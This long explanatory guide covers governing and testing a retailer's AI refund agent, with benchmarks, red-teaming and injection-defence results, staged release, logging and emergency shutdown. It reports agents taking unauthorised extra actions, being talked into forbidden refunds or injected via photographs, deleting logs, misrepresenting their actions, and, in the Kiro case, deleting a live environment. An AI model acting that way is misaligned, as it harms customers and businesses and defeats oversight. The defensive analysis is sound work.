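Many companies still rely on people to supervise agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argues that this kind of supervision often fails as a safety control because tired users approve requests without meaningfully reviewing them.

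On this view, approval is only one step in governing an agent. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, it is one possible response when a policy engine finds a doubtful action. Narrow credentials, fixed limits and running totals apply before a request reaches a reviewer, and fatigue doesn't affect them. They also reduce the number of requests, which gives reviewers more time for each.

The main argument for keeping a human reviewer is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. A reviewer might notice that four customers have sent photographs of the same torn sleeve, even if no rule compares photographs. Hossain and colleagues' experiment offers some support. Reviewers with the best display stopped 58 of 80 requests that were unsafe because of earlier steps, which a check of the action alone could not have caught. But in a separate test, software that tracked earlier steps detected 89%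 of violations, so a person was not the only possible safeguard.

In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that its automatic check missed. The commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, so the experiment was not a good test of whether people notice unforeseen problems. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

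The evidence favours using approval alongside enforced limits, never in place of them. The limits should block a $4,000 refund even if a tired employee would have approved it. When a disputed $300 claim depends on a photograph and a customer's explanation, a person with enough time and the right facts can make a judgement that the limits cannot.

Reviewers' decisions can also help improve the rules. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* separates edits that keep the agent's decision from those that change it. If staff often correct the wording of a message but still approve the refund, the retailer may only need a better template. If they keep rejecting claims because the item in the photograph isn't the one the customer ordered, the retailer could add an automatic comparison with the product picture and send only the mismatches to staff.

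## Testing whether the agent stays within its limits

The retailer now has permissions, rules, running totals and an approval queue for its refund agent. Before customers depend on these controls, the retailer has to test whether the model follows the written policy, whether software stops the model when it doesn't, and whether customers who are owed money still get it.

A good result on one of these can hide a bad result on another. If the model never proposes a refund above $100, the tests reveal nothing about whether the payment software would block one. Software that blocks every payment never breaks a limit, but it is useless. A tester should therefore keep three separate counts:

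| Question | What to count |
|---|---|
| Does the model follow the policy? | Forbidden actions it proposes, even if software blocks them |
| Does the software stop it? | Forbidden actions that take effect |
| Does useful work get done? | Legitimate requests that end in the right refund |

### Customer-service benchmarks

Much of the research on whether models follow company policy uses a family of benchmarks that began with *τ-bench* (2024). A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help the customer while following a written policy. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 115 tasks, including returns, exchanges and cancellations, in a simulated shop with 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's records, and it has to make the right changes to succeed.

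Early models often failed tasks on *TAU-bench Retail*, a leaderboard at Princeton University. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o completed 62.6% of the tasks, and the best model listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 72.2%.

A successor, τ²-bench, added telecom customer-support tasks in which the customer also has to do things on their own device. Current models have nearly solved these tasks, and the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%.

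A newer banking test is much harder. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a simulated bank with 698 internal documents, and an average task requires information from about 19 of them. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt. Even when models were given the right documents, the best result was about 40%, so finding the rules was only part of the problem. Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses separate runs, with 51.3% at the start of December 2026.

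The retailer's refund policy is probably closer to the older tests than to 698 documents, but a company with a sprawling policy should not rely on a score of 99%. Sierra also found that many models took the expected actions but added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. The retailer should count these extra actions as failures.

Benchmarks contain mistakes too. According to Princeton's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. A retailer that writes its own tests should have two employees solve each case independently and correct any case where they disagree.

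### Success once and success every time

An agent that handles a request correctly today may fail on the same request tomorrow, because a model's output varies between runs. Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If it succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With three successes in four runs, pass^1 is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%, pass^2 is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%, and pass^4 is zero. The benchmark's score is the average of pass^*k* over all its tasks.

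Consistency can fall quickly as *k* grows. If each run succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Failures tend to cluster in particular tasks. One model in *LOGIGEN* (2026) succeeded on 81.6% of τ²-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt and on 56.1% in four attempts in a row. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent, the second figure would have been 44%. The difference is larger on Sierra's banking test, where GPT-5.5 succeeded on 37.4% of tasks in a single attempt and on 20.6% in four attempts in a row, compared with 2% under the same assumptions.

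The retailer would therefore learn more from running 200 varied requests four times each than from running 20 requests 40 times each. Repeating a request reveals random failures, but a tester has to try many different requests to find the ones that always fail.

### The right refund by the wrong procedure

Most of these benchmarks check the final records, so they can miss a violation along the way. For example, an agent might refund the correct amount without first getting the customer's consent.

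In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the required procedure. In one example, an agent correctly files a customer's dispute with a bank but doesn't tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation, or where to send it. US rules require the bank to give that notice.

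Software checked the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language model judged the wording. The language model's verdicts matched an expert's in 88% of 120 runs. Yu and colleagues had used those runs to develop this judge, so it may do worse on new ones. But the expert agreed with 95% of the failures it reported, so most of them were probably real. The best of the seven models tested, GLM-5.1, passed both checks in 21.7% of runs. The seven do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

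The study also suggests that enforcement can guarantee customer confirmation without making the agent any better at its other duties. By default, the agent could only prepare a draft, and software submitted it once the customer had confirmed the details. The study compared this control with letting GPT-5.4 submit requests itself. Excluding the checks on submission, GPT-5.4 passed on both outcome and procedure in 20.8% of runs with the control and 18.3% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

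The retailer's $100 limit likewise won't make the agent tell customers they are dealing with an AI system. The retailer could have ordinary software send that notice at the start of every conversation.

### Customers who argue for a forbidden refund

Some real customers will plan to deceive the agent, unlike the customers in τ-bench. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built simulated customers that try to get something the policy forbids. One model picks out the relevant parts of the company's policy, others plan the conversation, and another talks to the agent. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes the specific forbidden action, not if it gets confused and does nothing.

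The researchers, who work at IBM, ran 20 airline and 30 retail scenarios four times each. These results are for attacks by GPT-4o:

| Agent under attack | Simple request, one attempt | Planned attack, one attempt | Planned attack, at least one success in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 42.5% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o, retail | 0.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, retail | 18.3% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

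The last column matters most for fraud, because a dishonest customer can try again and needs to succeed only once. The rates may be lower in the retail scenarios because those tested only one rule, that the agent must verify a customer's identity before taking sensitive actions.

Nakash and colleagues also tried to strengthen the agents' instructions. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each reply helped most, but when a planned attack was tried four times, it still succeeded at least once in more than 80% of cases. Many attacks relied on false claims that the agent accepted, which supports having the refund service look up facts in the retailer's own records.

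These models are now old. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested the same kind of attack on GPT 5.4 in 20 airline tasks, and it succeeded in 20% of runs when no software guarded the agent. Newer models seem harder to persuade, though the two setups differ. A 20% success rate is still far too high for an agent that can pay out money.

The simulated attackers could read the whole policy, which real customers often can't. But a shop's returns policy is usually public.

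### Results for enforcement systems

Several research groups have measured what happens when software checks an agent's actions. Each group below tested a system it had developed, and nobody has compared all of these systems under the same conditions.

#### ActGov

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) used prompt injections to test a system that checks every tool call against rules drafted by a language model. A solver looks for gaps in the rules before anyone uses them, and people reviewed the rules for the main experiment.

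Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with no defence and with four rival systems, using four models and two benchmarks. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 combinations of task and attack, half of which the researchers kept for the final test:

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
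| No defence | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL and ACE stopped every attack but kept the agent from completing any tasks. ActGov stopped most attacks, but with one model it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about 17 percentage points. With the other three models, the reduction was between zero and about three points.

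ActGov did better partly because its developers had refined its rules on the other half of the same benchmark. ActGov and Progent were closer on the second benchmark, AgentDojo. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov completed 75.5% of ordinary tasks and let no attacks through, while Progent completed 81.6% and let through 0.8% of attacks.

The rules also transferred badly. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules they had developed for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. A retailer that copied another company's rules could have a similar problem, so it would need to develop and test the rules on its own refund requests.

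The study didn't measure how much time ActGov adds. The solver, which is the slow part, runs before deployment, but ActGov still uses a language model to classify some details of a call while the agent is working.

#### AgentWarden

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, April 2026) describes AgentWarden, which removes tools the agent doesn't need for its current task and checks the remaining calls. When the task was summarising documents, it cut the number of tools by 73%. Sidik and Rokach compared it only with an agent that had no defence.

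The system made almost no difference on 949 AgentDojo attack cases, where the attack success rate fell from 90.3% to 88.9%. It also did little harm, as the agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 90.7%. Each check took 340 milliseconds on average, which would add about two seconds to a refund that needs six tool calls.

Sidik and Rokach explain the weak result by saying that these attacks arrive in the text a tool returns, while AgentWarden governs tool calls. But the attacks can only do damage through a tool call, so a likelier explanation is that they used tools the agent needed for its work. In the banking tasks, 92.4% of attacks succeeded with or without AgentWarden. The refund agent has the same problem, because it can't do its job without the refund tool. Removing other tools is worthwhile, but the retailer also has to check the order, amount and recipient of each refund.

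AgentWarden looked better in a second test of 500 tasks, 100 of them hostile. No attack succeeded, but the model itself refused 54 of the hostile tasks, so those runs don't show whether AgentWarden would have stopped them. AgentWarden blocked 38 others, and the remaining eight produced no dangerous tool call.

Of the 117 tool calls that AgentWarden blocked in this test, 78 used one of two tools that its rules always prohibit. About 22 of the other 39 were harmless attempts to write a file. Sidik and Rokach attribute these errors to unbalanced training data, in which 95% of the examples were calls that should be blocked.

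AgentDojo figures from different studies are hard to compare. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time in this study and between 3% and 7% in the ActGov study. The two studies used different models and attack settings, so a company should ask which model and settings a supplier used before relying on its benchmark score.

#### PolicyGuide and two other guards

Kang and colleagues separated tasks the agent should refuse from tasks it should complete, which makes over-blocking easy to see. They ran GPT 5.4 four times on each of 50 airline tasks:

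| Guard | Tasks to refuse, handled correctly | Tasks to complete, handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 100.0% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard checks tool calls with fixed code. It improved refusals by about ten points but halved the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed. PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same team, uses a language model to check each proposed change and explain what is missing. PolicyGuide gives the agent the next required step after every customer message.

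The retailer could apply this idea with little effort. When its software rejects a $200 payment, it could return a message that the refund needs approval, along with the name of the tool for proposing it. The retailer would still need its running totals to stop an agent that responds by splitting the claim into smaller payments.

PolicyGuide itself would be harder to justify for refunds. On 114 retail tasks, it raised the single-attempt success rate only from 80.0% to 80.9%. It costs about $0.40 per conversation, or $400 a day for 1,000 daily requests. For $400, the retailer could instead buy about 267 human reviews at $1.50 each.

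PolicyGuide also can't serve as a hard limit. If the agent immediately repeats a blocked change, the second attempt can go through. When the checking model fails, the agent continues without it. The success rate of persuasive customers fell from 20% to about 9%. That reduction is useful, but the retailer would still need its fixed limits.

### A test plan for the refund agent

The retailer can start by testing its software without the model. Engineers send requests directly to the gateway and the refund service, using test copies of the order and payment systems so that no money moves. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the customer owns the order and has had no earlier refunds.

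| Test | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid amounts | −$50 and $0 | Reject both |
| Small-refund limit | $99.99, $100 and $100.01 | Pay the first two, reject the third |
| Approval limit | Propose $500, then $500.01 | Queue the first, reject the second |
| Order value | $60.01 on a $60 order | Reject |
| Split claim | $90 on each of three orders by one customer | Pay two, reject the third |
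| Simultaneous claims | Five $90 claims on separate orders at the same moment | Pay no more than $200 in total |
| Wrong order | An order that belongs to someone else, then one that doesn't exist | Reject both |
| Lost reply | The same $40 refund sent twice | Pay once |
| Policy engine unavailable | $40 while the engine is off | Pay nothing and pass the case to staff |
| Running totals unavailable | $40 while the database is disconnected | Pay nothing and pass the case to staff |
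| Return to normal | $40 after both are working again | Pay |

Each test has a fixed correct result, so any other result is a bug to repair. Engineers should rerun the whole table of tests after every change to the rules, which takes minutes once automated.

They can then test the complete agent with simulated customers. Some should have ordinary claims, some want refunds they aren't owed, and some keep arguing after the agent has passed their case to staff. Other cases should contain an injected request in the complaint or in a photograph. This can be something easy to recognise, such as a refund on another test customer's order. The tester records whether the agent tried to pay it, whether the software stopped the payment, and whether the customer's genuine claim still went through.

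Some successful injections won't break any limit. If a customer is owed $40 on a $90 order and hidden text leads the agent to pay $90, the payment passes every amount check. The tester can detect the error only by comparing the payment with the correct refund, which staff have to write down for each case beforehand.

The tests should also cover the agent's messages. A reviewer should check whether the agent promised money, refused a claim that only staff may refuse, or left out required information. A second model can do this instead if a person reviews a sample of its verdicts.

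Suppose 1,000 simulated conversations give these illustrative results:

| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds requested | 300 |
| Agent tried to pay one | 12 |
| Payment software let it through | 0 |
| Legitimate refunds requested | 700 |
| Agent paid the right amount | 651 |
| Agent or software passed the case to staff unnecessarily | 42 |
| Agent paid the wrong amount | 7 |

The zero reflects only 12 tests of the software, because the model never tried to make the payment in the other 288 conversations. The retailer therefore also needs the direct tests, which check the software every time.

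### How many runs are enough

A test without violations doesn't prove that the violation rate is zero. Suppose the agent completes 300 runs without one. The highest rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the true rate were 1%, an agent would get through 300 runs without a violation about 5% of the time. At 1,000 requests a day, a rate of 1% means ten violations a day. For larger tests, a handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs:

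| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound | Violations a day at 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 30 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. But if the retailer can accept no more than one violation a day, 300 clean runs are too few to show that the agent meets that limit. A single violation in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 16 a day. For the 12 attempted payments in the simulated results, the bound on the software's failure rate is 22%.

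The calculation assumes that runs are independent and resemble real requests. Ten copies of 30 conversations don't count as 300 independent runs, because the agent may handle all ten copies of a conversation the same way. Requests used to improve the agent don't count either, because engineers have already fixed the failures those requests revealed, so the retailer should keep a separate set of cases for the final test.

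The 1% bound applies only to the mix of requests tested. If all 300 runs were attacks, it would apply to attacks rather than to all requests. With 20 such attacks a day, the retailer could expect at most one success every five days. But that estimate holds only while attackers behave as they did in the test, so the retailer still needs its caps.

Automated analysis can check the rule that sets a fixed limit, and a few direct tests can confirm that the payment system follows it, so testing the limit doesn't require thousands of runs. The retailer should save large samples for testing the model's behaviour, such as how it reacts to injected text or whether it promises refunds in its messages.

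### The cost of blocking too much

In the simulated results, 42 of 700 legitimate refunds (6%) went to staff unnecessarily. At 900 small refunds a day, staff would have 54 extra cases daily. At three minutes each, these would take 2.7 hours of staff time and cost $81.

The retailer can use the same figures to judge a stricter rule. Suppose a new check would prevent four wrong payments of $40 a day but send another 90 legitimate requests to staff:

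| Effect | Amount a day |
|---|---|
| Wrong payments prevented | 4 × $40 = $160 |
| Extra reviews | 90 × $1.50 = $135 |
| Saving | $25 |

Saving $25 is probably not worth it. The 90 customers would have to wait for their money, and the reviewers' workload would double, so they might miss more errors in the larger refunds.

Testers should follow each blocked case to the end and confirm that it reaches an employee with the order and the complaint attached. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund instead of the software passing the case to staff, the customer may lose the money rather than just time.

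The retailer should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. It might require that the agent make no errors in the direct tests, make no forbidden payments in 3,000 simulated conversations, and correctly pay at least 95% of legitimate small refunds without help from staff. The agent in the example paid 93% correctly, so it would fail the last requirement. Without a target set beforehand, a manager keen to launch might decide that 93% was good enough.

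An overall rate can also hide poor service for one group of customers. The legitimate test cases should include claims from people who write in clumsy English, attach no photograph or describe two problems in one message. The retailer needs enough cases from each group, because even if all 30 test claims in clumsy English went through, the true failure rate for such claims could still be almost one in ten.

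## Introducing, monitoring and withdrawing permissions

Customers will send the refund agent requests that testers did not think of. The retailer should therefore give the agent authority over refunds in stages and be able to withdraw that authority at any point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend increasing an agent's access and independence step by step, and reducing both when it fails.

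After interviewing 154 executives at 128 organisations, researchers at AWS also advised companies to begin with human approval and expand an agent's autonomy later: "Treat it like probation for a new hire" (Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). Unlike an employee, however, an agent that has passed probation can change overnight, because its supplier can replace the model inside it.

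### A staged release for the refund agent

The retailer's plan might look like this. All figures are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Records a decision on every request, while staff decide and pay | At most 12 wrong payments in 1,000 checked decisions on small refunds, over at least two weeks | More than 30 in 1,000, or the software would have let through a payment over a limit. Return to testing |
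| Small share | Pays small refunds and proposes medium ones for 5% of customers | At most 12 wrong payments in 1,000, and none over a limit | Five wrong payments in a day, or one over a limit. Return to recording |
| Full tier | Does the same for all customers | At most 12 errors in 1,000 medium refunds it proposed, before anyone considers raising the $100 limit | 13 errors in a week's 315 random checks, or one payment over a limit. Return to 5% |

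The figure of 12 comes from the 2% error rate that the retailer assumed when it set its tiers. Twelve errors in 1,000 is 1.2%, but an agent with a higher true error rate could achieve that by luck. The 95% upper bound is about 1.9%, so the retailer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 2%. The agent should also pay at least 95% of legitimate small refunds correctly, as in the tests, so that it cannot move up a tier by passing every case to staff.

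During the recording stage, the refund service runs all its checks and records the verdict but sends nothing to the payment system. Staff should decide each case before they see the agent's decision, because otherwise they may copy it. A second employee then checks a random sample, because the first employee may also have been wrong. Before the agent pays anyone, an engineer should request a $101 refund and confirm that the service rejects it, in case someone has left the policy engine in log-only mode.

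The retailer needs real payments to learn how customers behave once money arrives within a minute and what happens when a payment fails halfway, because recorded decisions can't show either. If the agent handles 5% of customers, it will pay about 45 small refunds a day, worth $1,800 in total, so the retailer can cut the daily cap from $45,000 to $2,250. Staff can check all 45 the next day in two and a quarter hours, and the agent will reach 1,000 payments in about 22 days. Software should choose the 5% at random and keep the same customers in that group, so that nobody can reach the agent by trying repeatedly.

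The conditions for moving back should make it possible to detect a bad agent without being triggered by every unlucky day. An agent that handles 45 payments a day would make five or more errors on about one day in 500 if its error rate were 2%, and on almost half of all days if it were 10%. But dishonest customers may take little notice of an agent that serves one customer in 20, so fraud could rise only after the full release. An intermediate step at 25% of customers would reveal some of this fraud at a lower cost.

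GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, staged its release of two coding agents by users and tools instead of by share of requests. According to its account in IMDA's framework, it introduced the agents in October 2025, for its own employees only. Employees could use them only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to servers that offer additional tools. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a vetted route to such servers, and it is now extending the programme to other agencies. It also found that constant approval requests tired developers, so it allowed some commands to run without approval inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. GovTech gives no numerical conditions for moving between stages.

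Slow decisions are also a risk, because some teams stop asking for approval if a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. Some of the organisations that AWS interviewed still use review processes from six-month IT projects. The retailer can avoid such delays by naming in advance who checks the conditions and how soon they must decide.

### What a log entry has to contain

Suppose the retailer refunds $200 for a torn sleeve on order 321, and an auditor asks about it six weeks later. The log should let her reconstruct the refund without asking the agent or relying on anyone's memory.

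| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 5512, 10:04 |
| Identity | Refund agent, release 14 |
| On whose behalf | Customer 789 |
| Arguments | Propose refund, order 321, $200, damaged item |
| Facts from the retailer's records | Customer paid $250, no earlier refund on this order |
| Rule version | Refund rules, version 37 |
| Verdict | Proposal allowed, payment needs approval |
| Approver | Employee 52, 15:10, for order 321 and $200 only |
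| Result | Payment system confirmed $200 at 15:11, with its reference number |

The release number identifies the exact model, instructions and tools that were running. The rule version matters because limits change. A $90 payment is normal under the $100 limit but a failure once the retailer has cut the limit to $50. The entry needs the result as well as the policy engine's decision, since the payment system can reject a refund that the engine allowed.

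Many companies would struggle to fill in the identity field. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that 68% of surveyed organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Agents that use an employee's login cause this problem.

The case number connects entries from different systems. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several agents that together mistakenly approve a payment. Because each agent keeps its own fragment of the record, nobody can work out which one caused the error. At the retailer, the sub-agent that examines photographs should therefore record its answer under the same case number as the refund.

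Companies can also log the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards a decision. IMDA reports that Google and several Singapore agencies did this when they tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application did not need. Its reasoning sometimes treated these details as relevant, or assumed that the agent had to include everything it received. Logged reasoning helps engineers find faults, but it is only the model's own account, so an auditor should rely on the arguments, the verdict and the payment.

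### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The refund service should write the log, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to change or delete entries. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. In the agencies' patching example, the agent deleted the firewall logs because someone asked it to, so logs can be lost even when the agent has no hostile intent. AI systems have also sometimes misrepresented their own actions, which is another reason to keep logs where agents cannot alter them.

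An administrator or an attacker could still edit the log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. Each entry *e* gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

If someone changes a $90 payment to $40 in an old entry, that entry's code and every later one no longer match. An attacker could recalculate all the codes, so the retailer should copy the latest code every hour to a separate system that the attacker cannot reach. Terminal 3, the company with the payroll agent, keeps a similar tamper-evident record that includes blocked actions.

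A permanent log should contain a reference to the customer's complaint, not the complaint itself. The retailer can then delete the personal text when the law requires it, without breaking the chain.

The log also misses any payment that bypasses the refund service. The retailer can find these payments by comparing the log with the payment company's statement every day. For example, if a $90 refund is on the statement but not in the log, it was made outside the refund service.

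IMDA recommends deciding beforehand how to respond to each kind of alert. The retailer might review a single refused $101 request at the end of the week but pause the agent after 20 refusals in an hour. It should stop the agent immediately if a payment has no log entry.

### How permissions grow unnoticed

An agent can pass every stage of its release and have far too much access a year later, although nobody ever decided to give it that access. Each of these changes at the retailer would seem reasonable at the time:

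| Month | Change | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March | Staff raise the $100 limit to $150 to clear a holiday backlog | Nobody lowers it again |
| May | An engineer lets the agent read all customer emails to investigate a fault | The access outlasts the repair |
| July | The payment company adds store credit to its refund tool | The agent can issue store credit, because the old rule covers the whole tool |
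| September | The head of customer service leaves | Nobody feels responsible for the earlier changes |

Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio attributes this partly to friction. He says companies put off restrictions until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams*, reports that 90% of organisations also press their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI projects. Delinea sells such controls, and "pressure" could mean anything from a polite request to an ultimatum.

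Employees also create agents that the security team doesn't know about. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents employees build inside sales and project-management software often run on their builders' credentials and bypass the usual controls. A sales manager at the retailer could build an agent to summarise complaints and unknowingly give it her right to approve refunds.

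#### Inventory, expiry and review

The central register of agents should list each agent's owner, purpose, tools, credentials and expiry date. In a survey of more than 300 security executives for Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do. Okta sells identity software and so has an interest in this finding, but a company can check its own position by comparing the register with suppliers' invoices, the automations that employees have set up in business software, and the login system's list of active credentials.

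With an expiry date, access ends without anyone having to remember to remove it. If the March increase had lasted seven days, the refund limit would have returned to $100 automatically. Permissions meant to be permanent could expire after 90 days unless the owner renews them. The software should warn the owner two weeks ahead, or the owner may miss the renewal and refunds may stop. The agent must not be able to renew its own permissions.

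Requiring owners to renew permissions serves no purpose if they renew everything with one click. The renewal request should therefore show how often the agent used each permission in the past 90 days. If the agent never used its access to customer emails, the owner should have to explain why it still needs that access. But frequent use doesn't prove that a permission is appropriate, since the agent might issue store credit every day without anyone having approved this.

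### When the model, instructions or tools change

Permissions can also become unsuitable when nothing in them has changed. A new model with the same $100 limit may believe false claims more often than the old one. IMDA recommends defining which events trigger a new review, including model and tool updates, changes in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. The retailer could use this list:

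| Change | What the retailer repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All tests, then the recording and 5% stages |
| Edited instructions | Simulated conversations, plus a week of recording if the edit affects who gets money |
| New or updated tool | The list of actions, the risk scores and the direct tests |
| Higher limit | The risk assessment, the direct tests and approval by the head of customer service |
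| Lower limit | The direct tests, and an estimate of the extra work for staff |
| New returns policy or law | The record that connects each limit to a policy clause |

IMDA suggests that minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may need only a light review. A light review is risky for an agent that handles money. Changing "ask for a photograph" to "ask for a photograph if helpful" looks like a refinement, but it could greatly increase the number of false claims the agent pays. The retailer should classify an edit by its effect in tests rather than its length.

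The retailer can run a new model alongside the old one, recording the new model's decisions while only the old one makes payments. With 900 small requests a day, it would soon have enough cases where the two disagree, and staff could decide which was right. The retailer should also keep the previous release ready, since the Australian Signals Directorate recommends being able to return to a version known to work. It can do so only if the supplier still offers that version, so the contract should require notice before the supplier changes or retires a model.

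### Withdrawing permissions in an emergency

Suppose an employee notices at 14:00 that the agent has paid 30 claims with the same photograph of a torn sleeve. The retailer could respond in this order:

1. The employee turns off the agent's payments in the refund service.
2. The authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent and cancels its refresh tokens.
3. Engineers stop every running copy of the agent and its sub-agents.
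4. The approval software freezes all refunds that the agent proposed.
5. Engineers establish the status of each unfinished payment.
6. They copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the customers' messages before anyone restarts or repairs anything.
7. Staff take over the open requests.
8. The retailer corrects wrong payments, repairs the fault and restarts the agent at an earlier stage with new credentials.

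The switch in the refund service comes first because access tokens can keep working after a cancellation. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without confirming with the authorisation server that it is still valid. At three refunds a minute, a five-minute token would allow 15 more payments, worth up to $1,500. The refund service checks the switch at every request, so it can refuse a request even when the token is valid.

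Sub-agents may have their own credentials, which keep working after the retailer blocks the parent agent. The refund service should reject any token that lists the refund agent anywhere in its chain of actors. Engineers should also check the register for sub-agents with separate identities.

Freezing the approval queue stops payments that blocking the refund agent would not. When an employee approves a $200 refund, the approval software pays it under its own identity. The employee may have relied on the agent's description of the claim, so someone should review these cases again from the original evidence.

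Unfinished payments need different treatment depending on how far they got:

| Status | What to do |
|---|---|
| The refund service has not sent the payment | Cancel it and release the reserved amount |
| The payment system has confirmed it | Record it and check whether the customer was entitled to it |
| The refund service sent it but got no answer | Ask the payment system, using the original idempotency key, and do not send it again under a new one |

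Returning the work to staff is probably the hardest part. At three minutes each, 900 small refunds a day take 45 hours, the full working day of about six people. IMDA warns that employees can forget how to do a process by hand once agents take it over. The retailer should train enough people and have each decide some small refunds every week. During the emergency, ordinary software could refund unopened items that the warehouse has scanned.

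Any employee on duty should be allowed to stop the agent, while a restart should require the head of customer service and an engineer. Stopping the agent by mistake for two hours would delay about 75 small refunds, but a faulty agent running at its maximum rate for that long could pay out $36,000.

The retailer should practise the whole procedure, measure the time from the alarm to the last payment, and check that customers' cases reach staff intact. Few companies seem to have done this. Economist Enterprise surveyed 804 decision-makers with support from Rubrik, which sells data-recovery software. The study found that 30% of organisations had fully tested their ability to reverse agents' actions, and 43% had recovery processes that did not cover all agents or types of incident, AAP reports.

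Even a practised response may come late. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took 15 hours on average in a survey of 600 security chiefs for the security company Trellix. At its maximum rate, the refund agent would reach its $45,000 daily cap in two and a half hours, so the cap would stop it long before an average security team would.

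### Two incidents in which an agent had too much access

#### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that customers used. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours (The Standard, *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*). The Financial Times also found that AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require (The Decoder).

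Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the event to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, this happened in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon also calls the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". In GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the company argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any tool or with manual work.

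Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the configuration, and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. But both accounts describe an access problem. If the newspaper is right about what Kiro did, a role without permission to delete that environment would have prevented the deletion, and a second reviewer might have. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, and The Decoder reports that it also added staff training.

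#### PocketOS

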